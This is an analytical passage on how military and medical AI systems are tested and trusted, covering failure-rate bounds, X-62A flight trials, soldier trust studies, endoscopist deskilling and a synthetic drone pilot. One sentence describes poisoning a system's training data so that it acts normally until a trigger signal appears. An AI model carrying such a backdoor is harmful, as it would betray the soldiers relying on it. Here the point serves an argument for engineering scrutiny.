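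Suppose now that everyone accepts a test as realistic, and that the machine never fails it. The result still leaves room for failures. If the machine fails in a proportion p of uses, and each trial is independent of the others, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester can ask how high p could be before such a clean record would have less than a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

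Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A machine that fails once in 100 uses would get through 300 trials without a failure about 4.9% of the time. A clean record of 300 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it does not rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, a battalion that used the machine 1,000 times a month would have about five failures. The true rate could also be far lower, so the 1% figure is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

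Auto-GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. If the recoveries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.18%, or one failure in 557 recoveries. But they took place on only 103 flights, and recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft, a pilot and the day's weather. If a hidden problem would have affected every recovery on a flight, the tests amount to 103 trials, and the bound rises to 2.9%. The right bound probably lies between the two.

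The rule also assumes that testers count every failure. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of trials, and its developer may start a new series of 300 trials whenever the machine fails. Each series has a 4.9% chance of finishing without a failure, but the developer has about a 40% chance of getting at least one such series in ten attempts. An official who sees only the successful series will think the machine has passed a demanding test. The FAA's retests need care for the same reason.

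Tests of a brittle machine may never include the condition that makes it dangerous. If that condition occurs in one case in 1,000, a random set of 300 trials has a 26% chance of including it at least once. Testers can stage the condition, but only if they think of it first.

Engineers often have good reasons to expect fewer failures than the bound allows. They do not need to drive 3,000 lorries over a new bridge to show that it will hold 99.9% of them, because they understand the materials and can calculate the load. They usually have much less of this kind of understanding of a system that learned its behaviour from data, so more of the case for trusting it has to come from trials.

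### Why updates and learning weaken the evidence

The rule of three applies only if every trial tests the same machine. If a developer changes the software after 300 clean runs, those runs count as evidence about the new version only if the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes show this by tracing which parts of the program the change could affect. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. If the developer discards the old runs and completes 40 clean ones before each new update, the bound on the current version's failure rate will never fall below about 7%, even after years of testing without a failure.

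A system that keeps learning in use changes between trials. It may well be improving, but a tester who combines the results is averaging over many slightly different versions of the machine, most of which no longer exist. Developers can avoid this by switching off learning before the tests and leaving it off in service, but then the machine can't adapt to anything new.

A long service record is more useful when designs change slowly, as they do with airliners. Downer argues that the calculations regulators use to predict a new airframe's reliability work in practice, even though they cannot work in principle. He attributes this partly to manufacturers changing their designs slowly, which lets engineers apply many years of service experience to each new model. A developer who replaces the software every few weeks gives up much of this advantage.

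Developers reasonably reply that updates also repair faults, and that a computer can repeat every earlier test overnight. They can run three million simulated trials as easily as 300, which would lower the bound to one in a million. But that bound would describe failures in the simulator. If the simulator misrepresents the weather or the enemy, running more trials won't correct the mistake.

### Soldiers in virtual and live exercises

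A US Army laboratory set out in 2023 to measure how much soldiers trust armed robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers in six events. Thirteen played a tabletop wargame and 26 fought in a virtual environment. Others watched demonstrations, trained with new equipment in mock battles or fired real weapons. The machines included armed drones and four-legged robots carrying guns.

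To make the virtual environment as realistic as they could, the researchers took its terrain and scenarios from the tabletop game and built in errors that people and machines had made in that game and in the live mock battles. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but it can add only failures that someone has already seen.

The live-fire event produced less orderly evidence. Researchers divided 18 soldiers into three groups to use a drone that dropped training rounds on static targets with varying success. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. Six other soldiers trained with the four-legged robot. It malfunctioned, and only four managed to adjust its sights and complete a round of practice. A virtual drone breaks only if someone programs it to, so soldiers who had used these machines only in a simulator could have formed a much better opinion of them.

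Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report whether soldiers trusted the machines more in virtual events than in live ones. Different soldiers took part and the equipment varied, so any difference in ratings would have been hard to explain. On the questionnaire, soldiers compared AI with a human "battle buddy" in tasks such as covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers analysed the answers from three events to see which questions went together and found four groups, one of which combined positive statements about trust in a way they could not explain. They concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or covered two things at once.

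The study is most useful as a warning about how to collect such evidence. To compare simulation with live trials, researchers would need similar soldiers to use the same machine in both, with the same successes and failures.

### From the simulator to a real jet

Lockheed Martin and the US Air Force Test Pilot School examined whether software could use in an aircraft what it had learned in a simulator. In the Have Remy project, students at the school helped train AI agents to dodge missiles, then let them fly the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for experiments. The magazine Aerospace America gives the fullest account.

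Lockheed Martin began by training dozens of agents in simple simulations whose conditions varied at random, a technique called domain randomisation. An agent trained on only one simulated jet may exploit features that the real aircraft lacks. Training it on many slightly different jets may prepare it for the real one, but only if engineers vary the right things and the real jet falls within the range they cover.

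The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where students watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in flight. At least five agents were then tested on about six real flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent fly. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

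The agents flew a real jet against simulated missiles. The flights could therefore show that an agent handled a real aircraft roughly as it had handled a simulated one, but not that it would escape a real missile. Participants made clear that they were testing whether the training would transfer to the aircraft, not whether the agents dodged every missile, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. All three participants whom Aerospace America interviewed agreed that the training had transferred.

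In flights against a simulated missile, the agents mostly rolled and pulled or weaved, as pilots expected. Sometimes they made moves that a fighter pilot on the project did not recognise as normal missile evasion. To go left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Deciding whether this was a fault or a discovery is a small case of Collins's regress. A pilot who trusts standard tactics will think the agent made a mistake, while someone who trusts the agent may think the tactics need revising. More flights against the same simulated missile would not settle the question, because the testers would need independent evidence of how real missiles behave.

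Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and claims "robust" transfer from simulation to flight. If each test point was a separate run, none went wrong, and five agents shared 100 of them equally, each agent would have 20 clean runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 14%. The company also reports that engineers could recreate an agent's behaviour in simulation, correct it and send an update to the jet within hours. This makes development much faster, but the earlier runs may have tested different software.

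Lockheed Martin showed Have Remy to the public partly to build trust in AI. According to Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), the head of its Skunk Works division told reporters that people would have to become comfortable working alongside AI, and that this takes trust. Flights arranged partly to make people comfortable can still produce good data, but a tester who wanted to know when pilots should distrust the agents would spend more of the flights trying to make the agents fail.

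The next trials replaced another simulated element with a real one. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent in the X-62A intercepted a live target 27 times over eight flights, using information from an operational sensor. A clean record of 27 independent trials would put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. These trials improve on Have Remy mainly in realism, because a real sensor can lose its target in ways that engineers did not build into a simulator.

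### A cockpit assistant and 24 test-pilot students

Stanford researchers and the same test pilot school have tried a more modest AI that leaves all the flying to the pilot. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes an iPad assistant that searches manuals and checklists during an emergency and returns guidance within seconds. The language models behind such tools can generate false information, so the team worked to reduce that risk.

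The researchers used a full-motion simulator for rare or cascading failures that would be too dangerous to stage in the air. They also had 24 pilots, whom FlightGlobal identifies as students at the school, fly a Learjet through two scenarios, one with the assistant and one without. They wanted to see how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose a hard-to-interpret fault.

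The simulator and Learjet tests only partly made up for each other's weaknesses. Failures could be severe in the simulator, but the pilots knew they were safe. The Learjet tests involved real flying, so the failures had to be mild enough for the pilots to survive bad advice from the assistant. Neither test put pilots in a real emergency with a serious failure, when the assistant would matter most.

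In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results. When these appear, readers will need to know whether half the pilots had the assistant on their first scenario and half on their second, since people tend to improve with practice. Twenty-four pilots may be enough to detect a large change in workload, but not to rule out rare bad advice. Even if the assistant misled none of them, the upper bound on the share of pilots it would mislead would still be about 12%.

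By then the team had already built a new version that talks and can process images, so the flights may yield good evidence about a product that no longer exists. One member of the test team said he learned from the flights which information pilots trusted under pressure and what follow-up questions they asked. These lessons may also apply to the new version, although a pilot could easily trust a voice differently from text on a screen.

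### Who should decide that a system is trustworthy?

Tests leave much to judgement, so it matters who judges. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025), a former Army officer and Pentagon official argues that the people who will use a military AI system should have the decisive say. He expects engineers to produce systems that are secure but brittle, and lawyers to care most about having someone to blame. He mentions radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field.

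Plummer rightly points out that a soldier knows the network will drop out and that nobody will have time to read a second screen, while an engineer may not think to test under those conditions. He proposes asking whether a system works over a poor connection, whether it reduces mental effort, whether soldiers can connect it to their other equipment without an engineer, and whether it fails gracefully. Testers could measure all of these. He also wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before an AI system enters production.

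He is less convincing when he measures trustworthiness by how widely people adopt a system. By that standard, Patriot was highly trustworthy in 2003, because its crews relied on it. In the experiments on automation bias, people likewise relied on machines that were wrong. If the Pentagon approved systems based on how much operators trusted them, developers would have a reason to make their systems persuasive.

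Engineers have a stronger case than Plummer allows. An enemy might tamper with a system's training data so that the system works normally until it meets a particular signal. A soldier could use such a system for months without finding anything wrong, while an engineer who knows how the attack works can look for it. Engineers can also calculate things that users can't observe, such as the last moment a jet can still clear the ground.

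The engineers who built a system and the officers who asked for it both want it to succeed, which is the argument for independent testers, who gain nothing if it passes. MacKenzie's trough is another reason to use them, since committed users may not hear about doubts unless someone outside the programme reports them. Independent testing does not help much if nobody acts on the findings, as happened with Patriot.

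These groups can share the work, and Plummer would weigh operators' trust alongside security and formal testing. Users are best placed to judge whether a trial resembles their job. Engineers should look for weaknesses that users can't notice, and independent testers should run the trials and count all the failures. Deciding who prevails when they disagree is harder. Plummer would give that power to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reporting directly to the defence secretary. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reports that a memo of January 2026 has since grouped the chief AI office with others under the undersecretary for research and engineering instead. Plummer expected that undersecretary's staff to favour the engineers' definition.

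### What happened to the Pentagon's independent testers

The Pentagon already has an independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which has overseen trials of new weapons for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he justified the cut in a memo by saying that the office did redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

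The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. News reports put the starting figure at 126, while Military Times counted 82 civilians on the staff. Depending on the starting figure, the initial cut was between 63% and 76%.

The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told GAO they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The gap in oversight is widest for systems the Pentagon buys through a faster route. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only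 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff feared that the armed services might use this route to avoid legally required tests.

Hegseth argues that delay also kills people. He said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in fighting with them. He may be right about a cheap drone that soldiers can easily abandon if it fails, since soldiers will soon learn more from using it than from another year of tests. The argument is much weaker for a system like Patriot, where a rare mistake can kill a friendly crew.

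GAO found a greater risk that flawed weapons would reach troops, but no confirmed case of this happening. The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because a smaller test office is also less likely to find one.

GAO has separately pressed the Pentagon to involve testers and users earlier. Its 13 recommendations included written agreements to get continuing feedback from the people who will use a system. According to a GAO presentation, the Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to adopt such agreements.

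Outsiders can now see less of what the testers find. On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon said enemies could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the law requires the office to publish the reports online, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation.

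The Pentagon's concern is reasonable for new reports, since a list of a weapon's faults would help anyone fighting against it. It is less convincing for old reports, which any foreign government could have downloaded years ago. Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's standard identity card. American soldiers normally carry one, so the crews who operate a weapon can probably still look up its faults. Outside researchers generally can't, nor can most allied forces, including British aircrews who fly near American Patriot batteries.

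## Does training make reliance better, or only greater?

A crew that has read about a machine's faults still has to recognise them at work, and training is partly meant to teach this. Instructors can teach soldiers procedures such as setting an autonomous truck's route and stopping it, and let them watch it brake for obstacles. They can also make the truck fail so that soldiers practise noticing the failure and taking over.

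A soldier who knows only the procedures can operate an autonomous truck but has little idea when to stop it. The Patriot crews' rote drills had the same problem. Watching the truck succeed gives the soldier a reason to trust it, but only on the kind of road the instructor chose for the demonstration. A soldier who sees it fail may learn when it goes wrong, or may come to distrust it everywhere.

### A team with an unreliable pilot

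In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested whether warning people about failures helps them deal with those failures. Thirty teams flew a simulated drone and photographed targets on the ground. Two participants in each team worked as navigator and photographer. They believed the pilot was a computer program, but it was a researcher in another room following a script, a setup psychologists call a Wizard of Oz study.

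Every team got one of three versions of the training, which consisted of a half-hour slideshow and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams had control training, which covered only the basics. Ten had "calibration" training. Their slides warned that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that the team would need to persist with it. During practice the pilot answered slowly, and a researcher told the team to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

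The last ten teams had "coordination" training, which encouraged them to share essential information promptly. In practice, their pilot waited 20 seconds before sending or requesting such information, compared with 60 seconds in the other versions. The researchers hoped the human team members would pick up the habit.

The teams then flew five missions. The first had no failures, and each of the others had two. Some were equipment failures. For example, the photographer's screen lost its flight data, or the photographer could no longer message the pilot. In other failures, the pilot itself repeatedly asked for information it already had or applied the wrong speed and altitude. In a simulated cyberattack, the pilot flew towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

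| Compared with control training | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better | No clear difference |
| Sending information before anyone asks | More often | No clear difference |
| Agreeing that "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference | Higher |
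| Trust on a longer questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The teams that had learned to expect the pilot's failures were no better at overcoming them. Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer the drone, so participants had to keep working with it or give up. In a job where the operator can take over, a warning might be more useful.

The coordination training helped with the pilot's failures, although the researchers had expected it to help with equipment failures. They suggest that the habit of sending information early helped teams get through to a confused pilot, while a broken link or a blank screen required skills the teams had not practised, such as passing a message through a third person. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the result. Each kind of training was also tested on only 30 of the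 pilot's failures, three for each of ten teams.

The result on trust is harder to interpret. After the last mission, the teams with calibration training trusted the pilot about as much as they had before any failures, while the other teams trusted it less. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as better calibration. But the pilot failed in the same ways for every team, and the experiment didn't measure how much trust it deserved, so the teams that lost trust may have judged it more accurately. Telling people to expect mistakes can easily make them more forgiving without making them better at spotting them.

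### Live fire at Fort Carson

In 2020 the US Army let a platoon try armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe the trial in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. The soldiers trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles before firing live ammunition. An operator and a gunner controlled each robot from inside a modified armoured vehicle, which had its own crew.

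Army evaluators scored four robot crews on seven engagements each, with 70 points out of 100 needed to qualify. The crews reached that score in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures were by a novice crew that was slow to find and hit its targets.

The soldiers had a low opinion of the equipment. The robots' operators rated their trust in the cameras and other systems that showed them their surroundings at an average of 26 out of 100, while the gunners rated theirs at 51. On a seven-point scale, operators rated the robot's trustworthiness at 1.6 and gunners rated it at 3.5, both below the neutral score of 4. Despite what Brewer and colleagues call substantial training, soldiers did many tasks by hand and adopted the new technology slowly.

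A researcher who calls this disuse would have to show that the technology would have helped, and there are good reasons to think it often would not have. Vehicle displays had technical faults, many features were still in development, and the robots could drive themselves only at limited speed. Soldiers said they were unsure how reliable the systems were, and they may not have been able to tell why something had failed. Caution seems sensible with an immature machine that carries a loaded weapon.

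However, the gunnery scores cannot confirm that the soldiers were right. Most crews shot well while doing much of the work themselves, but they might have done better or worse with more automation. Some of the distrust also came from gunners who thought poorly of the robot's self-driving although they had not used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. The Army could have learned more by having each crew cover the same course by hand and with the automation, in random order.

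The soldiers were there to give feedback on the technology, but their caution also meant they could learn little about the features they avoided. Volunteers in the pasteurisation plant likewise could learn little about the pump's automatic control when they switched the pump to manual.

Brewer and colleagues expect that better systems, training and hands-on experience will increase trust. More trust would be good if the displays stopped failing, but if it came from training alone, the soldiers would be relying more on equipment that had not improved.

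### Why rare failures are hard to rehearse

Suppose a truck fails dangerously once in 1,000 missions. A soldier who completes 50 training missions has about a 5% chance of seeing it happen. Instructors therefore have to stage the failure, and do so often because training time is short. Johnson and colleagues fitted eight failures into four missions.

Frequent failures in training can give soldiers the wrong idea of how common they are. Suppose an autonomous truck always hesitates before a dangerous failure, but also hesitates in 2% of missions without one. If instructors stage the failure in half of the training missions, a soldier who takes over whenever the truck hesitates will have a good reason 98% of the time. If the failure occurs in only one mission in 1,000 in service, that soldier will have a good reason only about 5% of the time. Taking over may still be worthwhile if it does little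 harm, but after dozens of needless interventions the soldier may well stop doing it. Instructors should therefore tell soldiers how rare the failure is and why they should still react to the warning sign.

Simulators let crews practice dangerous failures safely, but, as with testing, they can include only failures that someone has thought of. The designers of a Patriot training simulator would have had little reason to include the improvised standby arrangement that led to the F-18 shootdown. Trainees also know that an instructor may be about to introduce a failure, so they are probably more alert than they would be on an uneventful night shift.

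Another approach is to prepare people for disruption in general. Johnson and colleagues mention earlier research on "perturbation training", in which instructors interrupt a team's usual way of coordinating so that it has to find another. All-human teams trained this way coped well with new conditions. The method looks promising for failures like the broken message link, where teams with coordination training did no better than the others, but their experiment did not test it.

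### How losing a skill can make the machine look better

An operator who takes over from a machine has to be able to do the task. She also needs that ability to judge the machine, because without it she will miss many of its mistakes.

Suppose a machine examines images containing 100 tumours and finds 90. A doctor who would find 70% of tumours unaided looks at the same images. If she and the machine miss tumours independently, she will catch seven of the ten that it missed. If she stops practising and her own rate falls to 40%, she will catch only four. Three more tumours will go untreated, and she will have seen the machine make four mistakes instead of seven. As her skill declines, the machine will seem more reliable to her, although it has not changed.

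### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the colon with a camera on a flexible tube. Endoscopists look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

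In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen. It was switched on some days and off on others, so the same endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers compared colonoscopies from about three months before and three months after AI was introduced, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after its introduction.

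| Period | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That is about one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for every 17 examined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

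The main objection is that the patients or the centres may have changed when AI was introduced. The study did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study was 74% higher in the later period, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

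Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that the statistical adjustments removed all the differences between the two groups of patients. She also notes that the study has no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the colon while withdrawing the camera. Such records could have shown whether the endoscopists had simply started working faster.

The detection rate with the software on is another reason for caution. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. With the same endoscopists and patients, a similar gain would have produced a rate of about 36%. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than before AI arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Either a change in the patients or a loss of skill large enough to cancel the software's help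 would explain why detection was low after AI arrived, both with and without the software, and these figures aren't enough to tell which it was.

It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. Endoscopists found advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, about as often in both periods, and they found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one.

Even if AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because people with decades of experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In one experiment they cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI. In another, doctors reading mammograms detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. The distinction matters for training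 because the usual remedy for a fading skill is regular practice without the machine, which the Polish endoscopists already had.

### Studies that found no decline

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth on the lining of the colon) of at least 5 millimetres.

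Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced group's rate was about the same at the end as at the start. AI helped them while it was on, but there was no clear sign that they had learned from it or lost skill.

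The Norwegian study contradicts the Polish one less directly than it may seem. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a decline may last only as long as people keep using the software. The Norwegian study also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish endoscopists mainly overlooked small growths, as the steady figure for advanced adenomas might indicate, the Norwegian study could have missed a similar decline. And because it included so few endoscopists, its results for the experienced group do not rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points.

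*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison, because its endoscopists also kept using AI for some patients. One centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and recorded results for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas at the start. This counts against the idea that working with AI on some days necessarily makes people worse on others. But the endoscopists may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a modest harm from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also notes that the research team included developers of the software.

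Together, the studies make lasting harm to experienced endoscopists look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested, but they do not rule out a temporary loss of attention. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

### What a good test of training would measure

Training improves reliance if people afterwards rely on the machine more when it is right and less when it is wrong. As the earlier example of two operators showed, neither a trust questionnaire nor a count of how often people use the machine can measure this, and even people's overall success can be misleading.

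Suppose that a machine is right in 90% of cases, and that an operator who ignores it is right 80% of the time. Two courses might change the operator's behaviour as follows:

| | Relies on machine when it is right | Relies on machine when it is wrong | Final decision right, all cases | Final decision right when machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 50% | 88.6% | 40% |
| After a course that only builds trust | 90% | 70% | 90.6% | 24% |
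| After a course that teaches people to spot errors | 80% | 20% | 92.8% | 64% |

The course that only builds trust improves the overall result by 2 percentage points, because the machine is usually right. But the operator now corrects far fewer of the machine's errors, which an instructor who looked only at the overall result would miss. This trade-off may be acceptable for a navigation app, but it would be terrible for a missile battery that occasionally mistakes a friendly jet for a threat.

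A useful test would record each decision and whether the machine was right, and compare trained and untrained people. The 44 physicians in Pakistan who worked with ChatGPT had all trained in the use of AI, but errors planted in its output still lowered their scores. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training had made them less vulnerable to those errors.

Participants would need a real choice between using the machine and doing the task themselves, which Johnson's teams did not have. Some of the failures in the test should differ from those taught in the course, to show whether people had learned more than a list of failures. Testers should also check how well people do the task alone, and repeat the whole test after several months of ordinary work.

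Such a test has to be fairly large because the machine's errors are the cases that matter most. Suppose training reduces how often people follow the machine when it is wrong from 50% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, testers need about 93 errors in each group. If each person encounters only two errors, that means about 47 people with the training and 47 without it. Testers could use fewer people by staging more errors, but participants would then have good reason to trust the machine less than they would at work.

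## Can a synthetic agent do a crew member's job?

A researcher secretly played the pilot in the drone-training experiment, but in earlier work with the same kind of crew, the pilot was a real program. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it for the Synthetic Teammate Project, which replaced one member of a three-person crew with software and studied how the other two worked with it.

Unlike an autopilot, which holds whatever altitude someone sets, this synthetic agent had to learn from its colleagues by text message where to go and how high to fly, and resolve conflicts between their needs.

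### How the software pilot worked

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the agent and the experiments that led up to it. The engineers built the agent with ACT-R, a framework that psychologists have developed over several decades to simulate human thought. An ACT-R model has a memory, modules for seeing and moving, and a central set of rules for what to do in a given situation. The agent had 2,400 of these rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. One component interpreted incoming messages, another composed replies, a third flew the drone, and a fourth kept track of the situation for the other three.

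Over 120 test runs with simple simulated colleagues, the agent averaged 889 points out of 1,000 for its flying, while novice human pilots later averaged about 765. Real colleagues were harder for it to understand, so the researchers gave them message templates and asked them to write full sentences, avoid abbreviations and send everything about a destination at once. They also warned them that the agent would probably not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the destination H-area, because it looks too much like "here". The researchers could have spent longer improving the agent's ability to understand language, but they were more interested in how it would work with people.

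### What has to happen at each target

The crew has 40 minutes to photograph 11 or 12 ground targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer works the camera.

Suppose the drone is on its way to H-area. The navigator first tells the pilot that H-area is next and is a target, then gives the airspeed and altitude limits and how close the drone must get. The photographer then works out what the camera needs and asks the pilot to climb above 3,000 feet. If this breaks one of the navigator's limits, the pilot and photographer have to find another altitude. Once the drone is in range, the photographer takes the picture and tells the other two whether it is good. Without that message, the pilot may leave too early or waste time circling.

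A message can do harm if it arrives at the wrong moment. If the photographer's request for 3,000 feet arrives after the navigator has begun to describe the next destination, the pilot may apply the request to the wrong place. Typing also adds delay. In an earlier experiment with 20 all-human crews, half talked and half typed, and recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers more than a kilometre in that time. The typing crews did not score significantly lower than the talking crews, but scores tended to be higher when the delay was shorter.

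To measure coordination, the researchers record when the navigator gives the information (I), when the pilot and photographer negotiate (N) and when the photographer gives feedback (F). They then calculate a ratio for each target:

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the navigator's information arrives at the start, the negotiation happens after 60 seconds and the feedback comes after 90, the ratio is 90/30, or 3. If the information arrives after 70 seconds instead, the ratio is 20/30, or about 0.67. A ratio below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before they knew the limits. A higher ratio is not always better, since very early information is easy to forget, so the researchers also look at how steady the ratio is from one target to the next.

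### Software, novice and expert pilots

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018), in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, compared ten crews with the software pilot, ten with a novice human pilot and ten with an expert. The expert was an experimenter who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. The other crew members were all novices. Each crew flew five missions. The 2016 project report gives these averages:

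| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

McNeese and colleagues concluded that crews with the software pilot did as well overall as novice crews but were less efficient at each target. A crew can do equally well with a worse pilot because the crew's score depends most on how quickly it gets good photographs, while the pilot's score drops for warnings, alarms and straying from the route.

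The evidence does not quite show that the software pilot did the job as well as novice pilots. The crew scores did not differ significantly, but with ten crews of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Novice pilots also improved with practice, while the software pilot's own score fell between the first mission and the fourth, so a longer experiment might have found a larger difference between them.

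The software also stopped responding to its colleagues in four of the 50 missions (8%), although they were sending clear messages on time. The researchers treated these missions' scores as missing and filled them in with statistical estimates. This is reasonable for studying how people coordinate with a working agent, but an operator would count a pilot that stops answering as a failure.

These problems were hard to predict from the agent's score of 889 in rehearsal. Rehearsing with simulated colleagues tested only whether it could fly and follow the kinds of messages its engineers expected.

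### Information that nobody asked for

Researchers on this project call volunteering information "pushing" and asking for it "pulling". A good pilot tells the photographer that the drone is at 3,000 feet before the photographer has to ask. The pilot must therefore keep track of what the photographer already knows and will need next, which is harder than answering a question correctly. When a pilot only answers questions, the other crew members must remember to ask and then wait for a reply. They may also stop volunteering information, since they get none in return.

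Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software crews relied more on asking for information than on offering it unprompted, and that practice did not change this. They identify it as these crews' main weakness. The software crews gave fewer status updates than the others and repeated their requests more often. In the all-human crews, questions about what other members were doing became less frequent with practice, falling from 14.2 to 7.4 in the novice crews. In the software crews, they stayed between five and six.

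The counts support only part of this. Software crews asked fewer questions than novice crews even in the last mission, so they did not pull more information overall. The update counts also cover the whole crew, including the pilot. If all three members of a novice crew contributed equally, the navigator and photographer together gave about 12.8 of its 19.3 updates. If those two people volunteered just as much in a software crew but the pilot was nearly silent, the crew's total would still be lower. The agent's silence is therefore enough to explain the lower total, and it is uncertain whether its teammates also volunteered less. The message templates may also have discouraged casual updates.

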